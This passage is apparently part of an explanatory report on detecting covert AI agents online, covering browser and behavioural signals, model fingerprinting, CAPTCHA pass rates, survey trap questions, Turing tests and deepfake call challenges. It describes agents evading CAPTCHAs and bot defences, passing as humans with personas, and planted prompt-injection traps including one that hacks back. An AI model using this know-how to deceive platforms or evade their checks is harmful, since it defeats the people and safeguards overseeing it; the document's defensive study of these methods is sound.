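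Choudhary and colleagues blame the two-class design for the original errors, but they concede that a two-class detector would have caught the agents if its training data had included them under the label "bot". This suggests that training on agents, rather than giving them a separate class, made it possible to catch them. The separate class is still useful because it lets a site treat agents differently from scripts, for example by admitting a customer's shopping assistant while blocking a scraper. That distinction can fail, because scripts can pose as agents by using tools made for them, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

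The 39.1% figure also depends on the simulated bots, although the paper lists it among the results that don't. The detectors learned to tell people from bots using those simulations, so different simulated bots would have changed the share of agents classified as human.

The researchers removed features from the three-class detector one at a time to see which ones it relied on. Removing the four meant to capture an agent's cycle of pausing, thinking and acting made no difference to agent detection. Two others, how often the page registered pointer movement and how much the duration of clicks varied, were enough to catch every agent without mislabelling anyone as one. Playwright generates sparser pointer signals than a physical mouse, and its clicks are nearly uniform. The detector also caught all 1,274 sessions in which the researchers had made the agent's movements look more human, including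 524 that replayed movements recorded from people. It was therefore detecting the software that delivered the clicks, regardless of who or what chose where to click.

High recall can be misleading on its own. One detector in this search, which relied only on how straight the pointer's path was, also caught every agent, but it did this by labelling every visitor an agent. Its precision was 0.33 on data with equal numbers of agents, bots and people.

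The signal comes from automation software, so it cannot distinguish a covert agent from an assistant that a customer has openly asked to buy shoes, since both may use the same tool. It also misses a person who reads a model's answer on one screen and types it out on another, because a human does the typing. An agent whose input reaches the browser by some other route may not leave the same traces. The study covered one automation framework and one model, and Choudhary and colleagues treat its extension to related tools as an untested prediction.

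The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who do not type, scroll or move between pages, so a detector might have learned that typing meant an agent. The researchers removed every feature connected with typing and scrolling, and the detector still caught all the agents. But solving these puzzles requires plenty of mouse movement, whereas someone reading a long thread may not touch the mouse for minutes. A detector that depends on the amount of pointer movement could well flag such readers as agents, and this experiment would not have revealed that.

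### Identifying the underlying model

Some of an agent's habits come from the model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same software for operating a browser and the same tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script on the page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. A classifier could often identify the model from these records alone. Its F1 score for individual models ranged from about 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing.

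The most informative features were how long a model waited before its first action and how much the intervals between its actions varied. This is consistent with Choudhary's finding. Traces of the automation software were enough to separate agents from people, but they can't distinguish models that all use the same software, so smaller differences between the models become useful.

The results still depended heavily on the software. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on agents using one program and tested it on the same models using another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both programs brought the average F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier therefore recognises a combination of model and software, and a platform would need examples of each combination it wanted to identify.

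The weak point in detecting covert agents is that an operator may use a combination that nobody has recorded. The researchers tested this by leaving one model out of the training data and checking whether the classifier could recognise its sessions as unfamiliar. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar session gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Most models scored above 0.60, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, a model from ByteDance, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although it was the easiest model to identify when the training data included it.

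FP-Agent has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues designed it to choose among seven known agents and humans, and they did not test it on any other agent. Their agents differed enough from their students that an unfamiliar agent might still look unlike a person.

Knowing the model helps a moderator only a little. Thousands of unrelated people use the same popular models, so two accounts identified as using the same model may have different owners. Lugoloobi and colleagues also included no human visitors in their experiment, because they assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent. They present their findings mainly as a security risk for people who use agents, since a malicious site could identify the visiting model and choose a trick known to work on it.

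### What existing defences blocked

Research classifiers did much better than the products that sites already use. Wang and colleagues turned on two free Cloudflare controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site again. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare's public directory lists Manus as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks.

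FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's free controls favours it. It had trained on the same agents on the same site, whereas the free controls mostly target crawlers and assistants that Cloudflare already knows. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

Fayolle and colleagues tried a wider range of defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles that slow automated visitors down, and two combinations of several methods. OpenClaw, the software behind TomWikiAssist, got past all of them, as did Claude for Chrome when it used the model Sonnet 4.5. With another model, Claude for Chrome failed one of the CAPTCHAs. Yet the researchers' own classifier could identify almost every visitor from information that the same sites had collected but the defences had not acted on.

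One likely reason is that a wrong flag has no consequences for a research team, whereas if a company that protects a large part of the web had a false positive rate of even 1%, it would lock out enormous numbers of people. Outsiders also struggle to judge what the products can do, since they can't tell from a detection script on a page whether the site blocks anyone. *Detecting Bot Detection* notes this limitation. A site may record that a visitor looks like a bot and still let them continue.

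Most agents in these studies made no special effort to hide. Agents using coordinated disguise got past most of the defences in a November 2026 stress test, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), though the timing between their actions remained a possible way to detect them.

Security companies are responding by monitoring sessions for longer. Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor* describes a tool that evaluates behaviour across an entire session, on the reasoning that consistent human behaviour is harder to fake than a single convincing movement. Cloudflare is promoting its own product, but Lugoloobi's results give the general idea some support. The classifier's average F1 score rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after a hundred.

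Longer observation reduces honest users' privacy, because the same signals can identify them individually. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people by Crichton and colleagues, in which browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a session. A forum that promises its members pseudonymity would have to collect much of the data needed to identify them.

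## Puzzles and trap questions

A platform can set visitors a task and judge the answer instead of watching how they behave. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that visitors must solve to continue. A trap question looks like part of an ordinary form or page, but a particular answer marks the respondent as careless or automated. Both methods rely on people and machines responding differently, so they become less effective as that difference shrinks.

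### How CAPTCHAs weakened

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer sets and marks the test, so it costs a site almost nothing to run. But the site needs a task that nearly everyone can do and machines can't. If people often fail, the site loses customers, and if machines pass half the time, a bot's operator only has to try again. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that even a 50% machine pass rate is a critical failure and that a sound defence has to push it close to zero.

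The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters that software of the time couldn't read. Neural networks later read them better than people did. Sites moved on to grids of photographs, in which visitors pick out the squares containing some object, but image-recognition models eventually became able to do that too. The third type is a game-like task, such as rotating an object or matching icons. All three types remain common, according to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), although ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have little trouble with the first two.

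The games stayed difficult for AI agents the longest, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved one of the easier ones every time in Liu's tests. In a harder one called Bingo, the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line, and leading models succeeded in 80% to 90% of attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the puzzles, which lets an agent with a screenshot of the grid list the possible swaps, check each one against the rule and make two clicks.

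Making the puzzles harder didn't help much, because people already struggled with them. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, cites a 2023 comparison by Searles and colleagues. On the puzzle types with figures for both, bots answered 85% to 100% correctly and people 50% to 85%. The article likens a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof rubbish bin, which has to keep out the cleverest bear but still open for the least capable person. It also notes that an operator whose software fails can pay a service to have people solve the puzzles.

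### Which puzzles still stop current models

Two tests of the same 20 types of puzzle give a rough idea of how quickly agents are improving. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best agent solved 40.0% of the puzzles and people solved 93.3%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 4,000 new puzzles of these types. Three commercial models, none of them the strongest on the market by then, scored between 49% and 69%, and two human annotators scored 94.1%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles solved about 71% at the first attempt. The two tests gave agents different ways of operating the page, so not all of the increase reflects better models.

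*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports results by puzzle type for eight models. The five leading models read distorted text almost perfectly. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only 55.5% of the time, compared with an average of 90% across all ten types. The stronger models failed mostly when they had to keep track of a puzzle that changed with every move.

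Scores fell sharply when Song and colleagues also checked how the agent had reached its answer, for example whether it had dragged a piece across the screen. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24%, GPT-5.4 from 66% to 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71% to 45%. The check also makes the puzzle a behavioural test, with the same risk to people who don't use a mouse. The results tables have no row for people, so the effect on them is unknown.

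In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu and colleagues introduced 27 new types of puzzle, such as counting holes, judging the direction of shadows or spotting a shape visible only through its motion. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, although it attempted only 135 of the 519 puzzles, according to the project page. Agents often looked at the right part of the page and then did the wrong thing, such as pressing the submit button without dragging anything. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

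The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%. The experiment therefore shows that it's still possible to find such puzzles, but not that they'll keep working. AI companies are trying to make their models operate web pages more reliably, and they have since released stronger models than any in the test.

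Reports from September 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI models can solve CAPTCHAs. 爱范儿 reported that GPT-6 had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs and asks players to draw a perfect circle and park a car. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 got stuck on the CAPTCHA for a new account at PyPI, an index of Python software. The model was taking part in a security test that Anthropic had connected to the open internet by mistake. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, compared the two reports and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe.

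On a CAPTCHA that asked for the shape that didn't match the others, Mythos 5 went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired. It also took a while to notice that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* found a similar problem with GPT-5 on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Its long reasoning ran into the time limit, so it did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (56%). Time limits may therefore stop some agents that could eventually solve the puzzle, but they also shut out people who are slow. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked in biology for years, couldn't get past level 4 of Agarwal's game because he couldn't work out what counted as a vegetable.

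Failing a CAPTCHA is weak evidence that a visitor is an agent. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of accounts are agents, that everyone gets one attempt, and that the agents do as well as the best general-purpose model in each test.

| Puzzles | People who passed | Best model's pass rate | Share of failures that would be agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 93.3% | 40.0% | 8% |
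| Zhang and colleagues | 94.1% | 69.2% | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98.8% | 5.9% | 44% |

Even if a puzzle stopped 94% of agents, most of those who failed it would be people. Sites usually let visitors try again, which helps honest users but also gives agents more chances. Zhang's specialised model solved 86% of the puzzles when allowed five attempts. The human pass rates come from small groups of volunteers or annotators, so the general public may do worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be a heavier burden for people with disabilities.

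### Trap questions in paid surveys

Online survey panels pay their members a small sum for each questionnaire. The payment attracts scripted bots and people who click through without reading, so researchers have long planted questions to catch both. An attention check might tell the respondent to choose a particular answer, or ask about a passage on the previous page. A consistency check compares answers that should fit together, such as a person's age and the ages of their children. Researchers also ask about impossible events, such as a personal visit to the moon, on the theory that careless respondents will sometimes say yes.

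A newer type of question, the "reverse shibboleth", is easy for a language model but too hard for most people, so a good answer raises suspicion that the respondent is an AI.

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested all of these on a survey agent in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, November 2025). The agent took each test 300 times, as a different invented respondent each time.

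| Type of question | Example | Suspicious answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Follow an instruction in the question | A wrong answer | Passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials |
| Impossible event | Have you been elected president? | Yes | Never said yes |
| Reverse shibboleth | Quote the US Constitution exactly | A correct answer | Declined 97.7% of the time |
| Direct challenge | Type 17 if human, or the start of pi if a language model | Digits of pi | Typed 17 every time |

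The agent made ten mistakes in the 6,000 trials, which covered 20 attention checks from published research. Most of these checks catch bored people and crude bots by asking respondents to read carefully and follow instructions. Language models are good at both, so one should expect a near-perfect score.

The agent's answers were also consistent with one another. Reported rent rose with income, and invented respondents over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events. One, an 88-year-old with three children, explained that they were grown up. Among the reverse shibboleths, the agent attempted a calculus problem most often, in 11.7% of trials, mainly when the invented respondent had a postgraduate degree.

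Westwood found some signs that might reveal the agent. It named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for an ordinary respondent. It also never agreed with two statements on a scale that measures desire for chaos. A panel might notice such patterns across hundreds of respondents, but they are weak evidence about one person, who may know the capitals from school or have looked them up.

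A few undetected agents can change which candidate leads a close poll. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated how many fake respondents would have changed the leader. The number ranged from 10 to 52, or roughly 1% to 3% of an average sample.

### The dispute over Westwood's experiment

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that Westwood's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than his title suggests. It distinguishes between a person who takes help from a model, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own membership of a panel. Westwood demonstrated the second, on a survey he had set up himself. Panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep records of each member's past behaviour, check devices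 and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent with its own membership would also have to build a credible history and pass those checks, which Westwood didn't test.

Westwood's method supports this objection. To save time, he generated the answers for the 300 invented respondents without entering them into a live survey page. The 99.8% therefore measures the quality of the answers, not whether a panel would have noticed the agent's device, typing or pointer movements.

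Another of their complaints, that Westwood withheld his code, is only partly fair. According to his manuscript, he published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey platform, to prevent misuse. The published code is enough to verify the attention-check results, but not to test the complete agent against a panel.

The critics have an interest in the outcome. Rothschild used to advise Prolific, and another of the reply's five authors, Andrew Gordon, works there. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. Neither their interest nor the rejection makes the argument wrong, and the distinction between one survey and a lasting account is sound.

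In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon reports Prolific's own test of its bot check, with 125 people and five agents that each took the same survey 25 times. The check classified every session correctly. This suggests that technical checks can catch agents whose answers look fine, which agrees with the experiments on browser and behavioural signals.

But the human sample was again small, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, close to the upper limit for Wang's classifier. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so they were probably more typical than the panel's newest or oddest members. Westwood's agent was not among the five, though Gordon has invited him to submit it.

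Gordon's test doesn't settle the main objection either, because his agents also took a single survey. Neither side has published an experiment in which an agent joins a panel, takes surveys for months and tries to avoid being removed. They also disagree about the incentive to try this. Westwood puts the cost of completing a survey at about five cents, compared with typical pay of $1.50. Gordon replies that fraud only pays at scale, and that panels limit each person to one account and ration the surveys. His argument depends on how well panels can enforce the account limit, and attention checks don't help with that.

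### Text that only an agent would read or obey

A page can contain text that people don't see, or would ignore, but that a language model may treat as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection when an attacker does it. Defenders can use it as a trap. For example, a survey question can include a hidden line that asks for a specific unusual word in the answer. Anyone who uses the word has probably passed the page through a model.

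Most of the research concerns agents that break into computer systems. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a server that Reworr and Volkov put on the internet as bait, with planted instructions to expose AI agents among its attackers. They also analysed the timing of the replies. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented at USENIX Security, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) developed a broader set of defences. A "cloak" hides valuable systems behind misleading information, "honey" is bait designed to attract a language model and reveal it, and a "trap" keeps the agent busy, for instance in a loop.

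These defences work only if the planted text reaches the model, the model has the weakness they target, and the agent acts on what it reads without a person stepping in. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues exploit biases, limited memory and problems with tokenization (the way a model splits text into pieces). The tool that accompanies *Cloak, Honey, Trap* plants text in the networks that AI agents attack. An attacking agent has to read whatever it finds there, but an agent on a forum may receive only a screenshot of the page, which doesn't show hidden text.

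The assumption that models obey planted text is also becoming less reliable. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models and build the surrounding software to resist prompt injection. They have good reason to, since the same weakness would let a malicious shop take over a customer's assistant. Some attacking agents can also recognise traps and avoid them, but *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised.

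Few studies compare traps with an equally secure system that has none, as *Optional Traps* points out, so it is hard to say how well they work overall. A forum or survey panel would also need to measure how often honest users trigger the trap. A screen reader may read hidden text aloud to a blind user, who then follows the instruction. A person who pastes a question into a chatbot for help with the wording will paste the hidden line too. The trap then shows that a model read the page, but the account may still belong to a person who is making the decisions.

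Some traps also counterattack. One mode of Mantis, a system by Pasquini and colleagues, leads the attacking agent to compromise its operator's machine. *Say Shibboleth* describes this as a form of hacking back and therefore not generally usable. It would be indefensible on a shopping site or forum, where the "attacker" may be a customer's assistant. A trap that only records a response does far less harm when it catches the wrong visitor. However, it can't show that a visitor is human, because an agent that ignores the hidden text looks just like a person who never saw it.

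### Tasks that people get wrong

If agents are too good at following instructions, a platform might look for human weaknesses instead. People make predictable errors or slow down on many psychological tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, they take longer to name the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour. Respondents who show no such effect might be machines. Westwood similarly calls superhuman accuracy and unnaturally perfect logic a first step towards new detection methods. Gordon's survey included "cognitive traps", but he gives no separate results for them.

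An agent may be able to make the expected mistakes, as Westwood's agent already did to some extent. It named 30% of state capitals correctly when posing as someone who had not finished high school, compared with 95.5% when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and its spelling was worse in the first case. Adjusting knowledge and spelling is probably easier than reproducing a delay of a fraction of a second, but these results suggest that counting errors alone won't catch agents for long.

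Questions without a right answer partly avoid this problem, because they test a machine's habits rather than its abilities. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow. Two models chose red in all 20 trials, and two others chose blue in all 20. With ten such questions, the researchers identified with 99% accuracy which of 25 models was answering. Plenty of people would also choose blue, so a platform that wanted to tell models from people, rather than from each other, would first have to collect human answers to the same questions.

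The greater danger is to honest people who don't make the usual mistakes. Suppose 70% of people get a task wrong and 90% of agents get it right. On a platform with a million accounts, 1% of them agents, flagging every correct answer would catch 9,000 agents and 297,000 people. A platform could instead use five such tasks and flag only accounts that get all five right. If results on the five tasks were independent, this would flag about 5,900 agents and 2,400 people, for a precision of 71%.

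A person's results on the five tasks are unlikely to be independent. Someone trained in statistics who avoids one classic error of reasoning will probably avoid the next. If just 2% of people were good at all five tasks, the platform would wrongly flag about 22,000 people and precision would fall to 21%. These figures are invented, but the platform would keep flagging the same people however many tasks of this kind it added.

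Westwood warns that harder puzzles, such as complex language or logic tasks, could instead filter out people with less education, non-native speakers and people who make less mental effort. A platform that used both methods could therefore exclude users who make very few mistakes as well as those who make many.

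## Live conversation, voice, video and fast play

In a live exchange, the other party reacts to each reply and expects the next one within seconds, whereas a survey question or a CAPTCHA requires only one answer, which an agent can work out unobserved. A platform can test a suspected account by asking its user to chat live, take a phone call or appear on video. Fast games put similar pressure on an agent during ordinary play.

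Fast interaction leaves little time to consult a model or relay an answer. Someone who types an interviewer's question into a chatbot and reads out the reply adds a delay to every turn. So does an agent that takes a screenshot, waits for a model and then acts. A four-second gap is awkward on a phone call but normal in a text chat, where people often need that long to type.

Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for than fixed ones. If an applicant mentions that she grew up in Lyon, the interviewer can ask how she got to school, and ten minutes later ask something that depends on her answer. A scripted bot soon runs out of prepared answers, but a language model does much better because its software normally gives it the whole conversation so far each time it replies.

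An agent on a voice or video call also has to keep several channels consistent. Its lips have to match its words, its face has to react while the other person is talking, and its voice has to stay the same throughout. It may write perfect sentences but still react wrongly, for example by continuing to smile when it hears bad news.

A live test can also take up an operator's time on every account. An operator who must personally spend five minutes on each of 10,000 accounts needs about 833 hours. Hiring people to do this at $5 an hour would cost roughly $4,200, or 42 cents per account, which might deter a spammer but not a ticket broker.

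The platform also has to pay its interviewers, and it has to interview honest users as well as agents. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, a five-minute interview with every user would take about 83,000 hours. Interviewing only the 19,400 accounts the detector flagged would take about 1,600 hours. If an agent can pass the interview by itself, the operator pays almost nothing, while the platform's cost stays the same. The value of a live test therefore depends mainly on whether current models can pass as people in it.

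### Turing tests in text

In a standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each. They first released the results in 2025. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Some models received only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, while others also received a persona, a description of the kind of person to imitate.

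The published version adds a replication with 15-minute games. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
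| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The rows with a persona matter most to a platform, because anyone running a covert agent has a reason to give it one. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games. ELIZA's low scores show that interrogators were not guessing throughout. Even with 15 minutes, they did no better than guessing against LLaMa or GPT-5. Extra time may still help somewhat. Interrogators recruited through Prolific mistook LLaMa for the human less often in 15-minute games than in five-minute ones, and within the five-minute study, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in games that lasted longer.

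The software delayed each model's reply according to the length of the messages, so interrogators could not identify a model by its speed. A platform that records typing has evidence these interrogators lacked.

Most interrogators made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models' training data contains so much about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its instructions, but few tried this, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics worked or better interrogators happened to use them. Neither familiarity with chatbots nor knowledge of language models predicted accuracy. The interrogators were ordinary people without practice or feedback, so these experiments don't show whether trained moderators would do as badly.

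The undergraduates were somewhat harder to fool than the Prolific group, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. This suggests a small community might detect AI better by asking about things only its members know. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a similar idea in Finland. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has less training data than English and whose written and spoken forms differ greatly. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

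The Finnish judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, and three were undecided. With so few games, their true accuracy could be as high as about 70%, so the result doesn't prove that Finns can't recognise the model. One popular clue, colloquial Finnish, was misleading. Judges cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds and were right in only two. In most of the others, the model had written the colloquial answer.

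Follow-up questions did not help much either. Judges based their decision on consistency with earlier answers in only nine of 178 rounds, and were wrong slightly more often than right. They may not have pressed hard enough. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear and other bodily experience. So specialist questions may still work in some communities, but a moderator would need to know which ones.

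The interrogator knows that exactly one of two partners is a machine, but a moderator usually talks to one account and has nobody to compare it with, which makes the moderator's task harder. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted with one partner for two minutes. They were right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against bots. If half the partners were human, the players mistook about a quarter of the humans for bots. If only 1% of accounts were agents, fewer than three in a hundred accounts that such players called bots would really be agents.

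In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones concludes that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. A short chat is still worth trying when it takes little effort, because some agents have no persona and some admit what they are, as TomWikiAssist did. But a convincing conversation should hardly reduce a moderator's suspicion of an account that looks automated for other reasons.

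### Voices that an agent generates

AI was less convincing as a human in speech, at least until late 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine voice systems and had 397 listeners judge these recordings alongside conversations between people. Listeners took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. The systems kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath.

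Listeners had fewer clues than a live caller would, because they could not ask questions and the researchers had evened out the pauses and left out many human conversations with interruptions. But the systems tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI companies have since released newer models, so the gap may be smaller now.

Listening was a poor way to screen a large platform, even against those older systems. Listeners judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. If one account in a hundred were an agent, a false positive rate of 13% would mean that at most about 7% of flagged accounts were agents.

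### Unpredictable requests on a call

Many fake calls involve a real person whose voice or face software replaces with someone else's. Asking whether the caller is live achieves little here, because a live person is moving and talking. A challenge-response test instead asks for an unpredictable action that is easy for a person but likely to distort the fake. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this for calls, and *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes how it works for voices:

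1. The system asks the caller to perform a task.
2. It checks that the caller did the task, since silence would contain no distortion.
3. It compares the voice before and during the task, in case the caller turned the fake off or spliced in another voice.
4. It looks for distortions that the voice software has introduced.

Choosing the task at random prevents a caller from playing a prerecorded response. The caller can still generate a response live, so the test also depends on the software handling the task badly.

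In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 voice tasks with 100 people and made 1.6 million fake samples from their recordings. On ordinary speech, a detector's AUROC was 56.0%, barely better than guessing. It rose to 88.7% with the ten most useful tasks, which included whispering and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. On a harder set of samples, people working alone were right 72.6% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 84.5% when the researchers showed them the machine's result and used that result for the cases they were unsure of, but the machine alone reached 87.7%.

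Challenge tasks can go out of date quickly. In Mittal's tests, six of nine tasks from earlier research no longer worked against a newer voice converter. A platform that uses such tasks would have to keep testing them against current software, much as it would with CAPTCHAs.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on faces. Six volunteers took part in 108 video sessions, 36 with their own face and 72 with one of two live face-swapping tools. After holding still for two seconds, they followed random instructions to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face. An existing detector separated real faces from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the requested actions.

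Asking people to turn their heads seemed to work best, but the sample was too small to rank the requests. Against one of the tools, detection was worse when people covered part of their face (AUROC 0.840) than when they held still (0.910). That tool may handle objects in front of a face better.

Fake sessions also took longer to pass the software's checks, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds for the two tools and 3.1 seconds for real faces, partly because the fake video had to be generated and transmitted. Timing alone gave an AUROC of only 0.732, but it worked best on the task of covering the face, where the images were least reliable against one tool, so platforms could combine the two kinds of evidence. The complete system missed 2.8% of the fake sessions and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%).

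These results apply only indirectly to covert agents. A person operated every fake in Firc's experiment, and Mittal's test assumes a human caller behind the altered voice. The person understands and carries out the request, while the test looks for flaws in the disguise. An agent with a fully synthetic face has no person behind it, so it must also understand the request and generate the movement itself.

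*Avatar Forcing* (2026) describes a talking head that responds to the other person's speech and expressions after about half a second. *EmbodiedHead* (2026) runs a listening and speaking avatar in real time on a single consumer graphics card, and *AVTR-1* (2026) offers open software for complete video conversations on a local machine. So a face that appears to listen and answers without an obvious delay is no longer good evidence that a person is there.

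An unusual physical request may still expose an AI avatar. These systems animate a head to fit a conversation, and presumably weren't built to cover the left eye while leaning back. An interviewer could also interrupt and listen for a delay before the avatar stops talking. *AVTR-1* measures this delay for its own avatar. But a platform can't assume that accuracy figures from face-swap experiments apply, because an autonomous avatar may fail on different requests.

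### Remote hiring interviews

Employers face these problems when they hire people they never meet. In January 2025 the FBI reported that North Korean IT workers had used AI and face-swapping in video interviews to hide their identities. The United States and ten allies have warned that these workers send their pay home to fund North Korea's weapons programmes (The Straits Times, *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*, 2026). *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated one such group, which used AI in interviews and a "laptop farm" in the United States, where helpers keep company laptops so that distant workers appear to be local.

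An applicant flagged as fake is more likely to be fake when fake applicants are more common. Fortune (2025) reports that about 100 of 827 applications for one software job at the security company Pindrop came with fake identities. If all the fake applicants had used face swaps and Firc's error rates held, about 55% of the applicants flagged as fake would have been fake, compared with 8% if only 1% of applicants were fake. An employer could reasonably ask flagged applicants for a second interview, but shouldn't reject them on that evidence alone.

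The FBI has recommended asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, which may make an AI-generated video malfunction (quoted in KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes*). Firc's results suggest that a wave that causes no malfunction is only weak evidence of a real face. But those results concern a software detector and a hand held over the face, and an interviewer who watches a moving hand may notice other flaws.

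*North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, lists reluctance to join live video or unscheduled calls as another warning sign. Unscheduled calls give an impostor less time to prepare. But an honest applicant may be at work, on a train or looking after a child, so refusing one unscheduled call is much weaker evidence of fraud than refusing several scheduled ones.

Meeting in person avoids the problem of judging the video, though it is not an option for a forum with members in fifty countries. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, describe a Japanese case in which a suspected deepfake applicant withdrew after the employer required attendance in person. Later checks linked the submitted identity to a real executive. Such a requirement does not necessarily deter honest applicants. In a Gartner survey (2025), 62% of candidates said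 they would be more likely to apply if an employer required in-person interviews.

Ho and colleagues also mention an impostor who posed as a Ferrari executive until the recipient asked about something the real executive would know. Such a question works between colleagues, but interviewers have no shared past with new applicants, and moderators have none with the holders of new accounts.

Most of these cases are about identity. A North Korean worker who uses a false face on camera may do the job himself, perhaps with AI help. Detecting the false face would justify rejecting him, but it would not show that the applicant was an AI agent.

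### Reaction time and tempo in games

Fast games require players to respond quickly throughout. People usually need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and longer if they have to choose between responses. An agent that sends a screenshot to a large model and waits for instructions will often be too slow. In a chess game with one minute per player, 40 moves leave an average of 1.5 seconds each, and a model that needs five seconds per move would run out of time after 12 moves. Speed doesn't help detect such a model in games that allow days per move.

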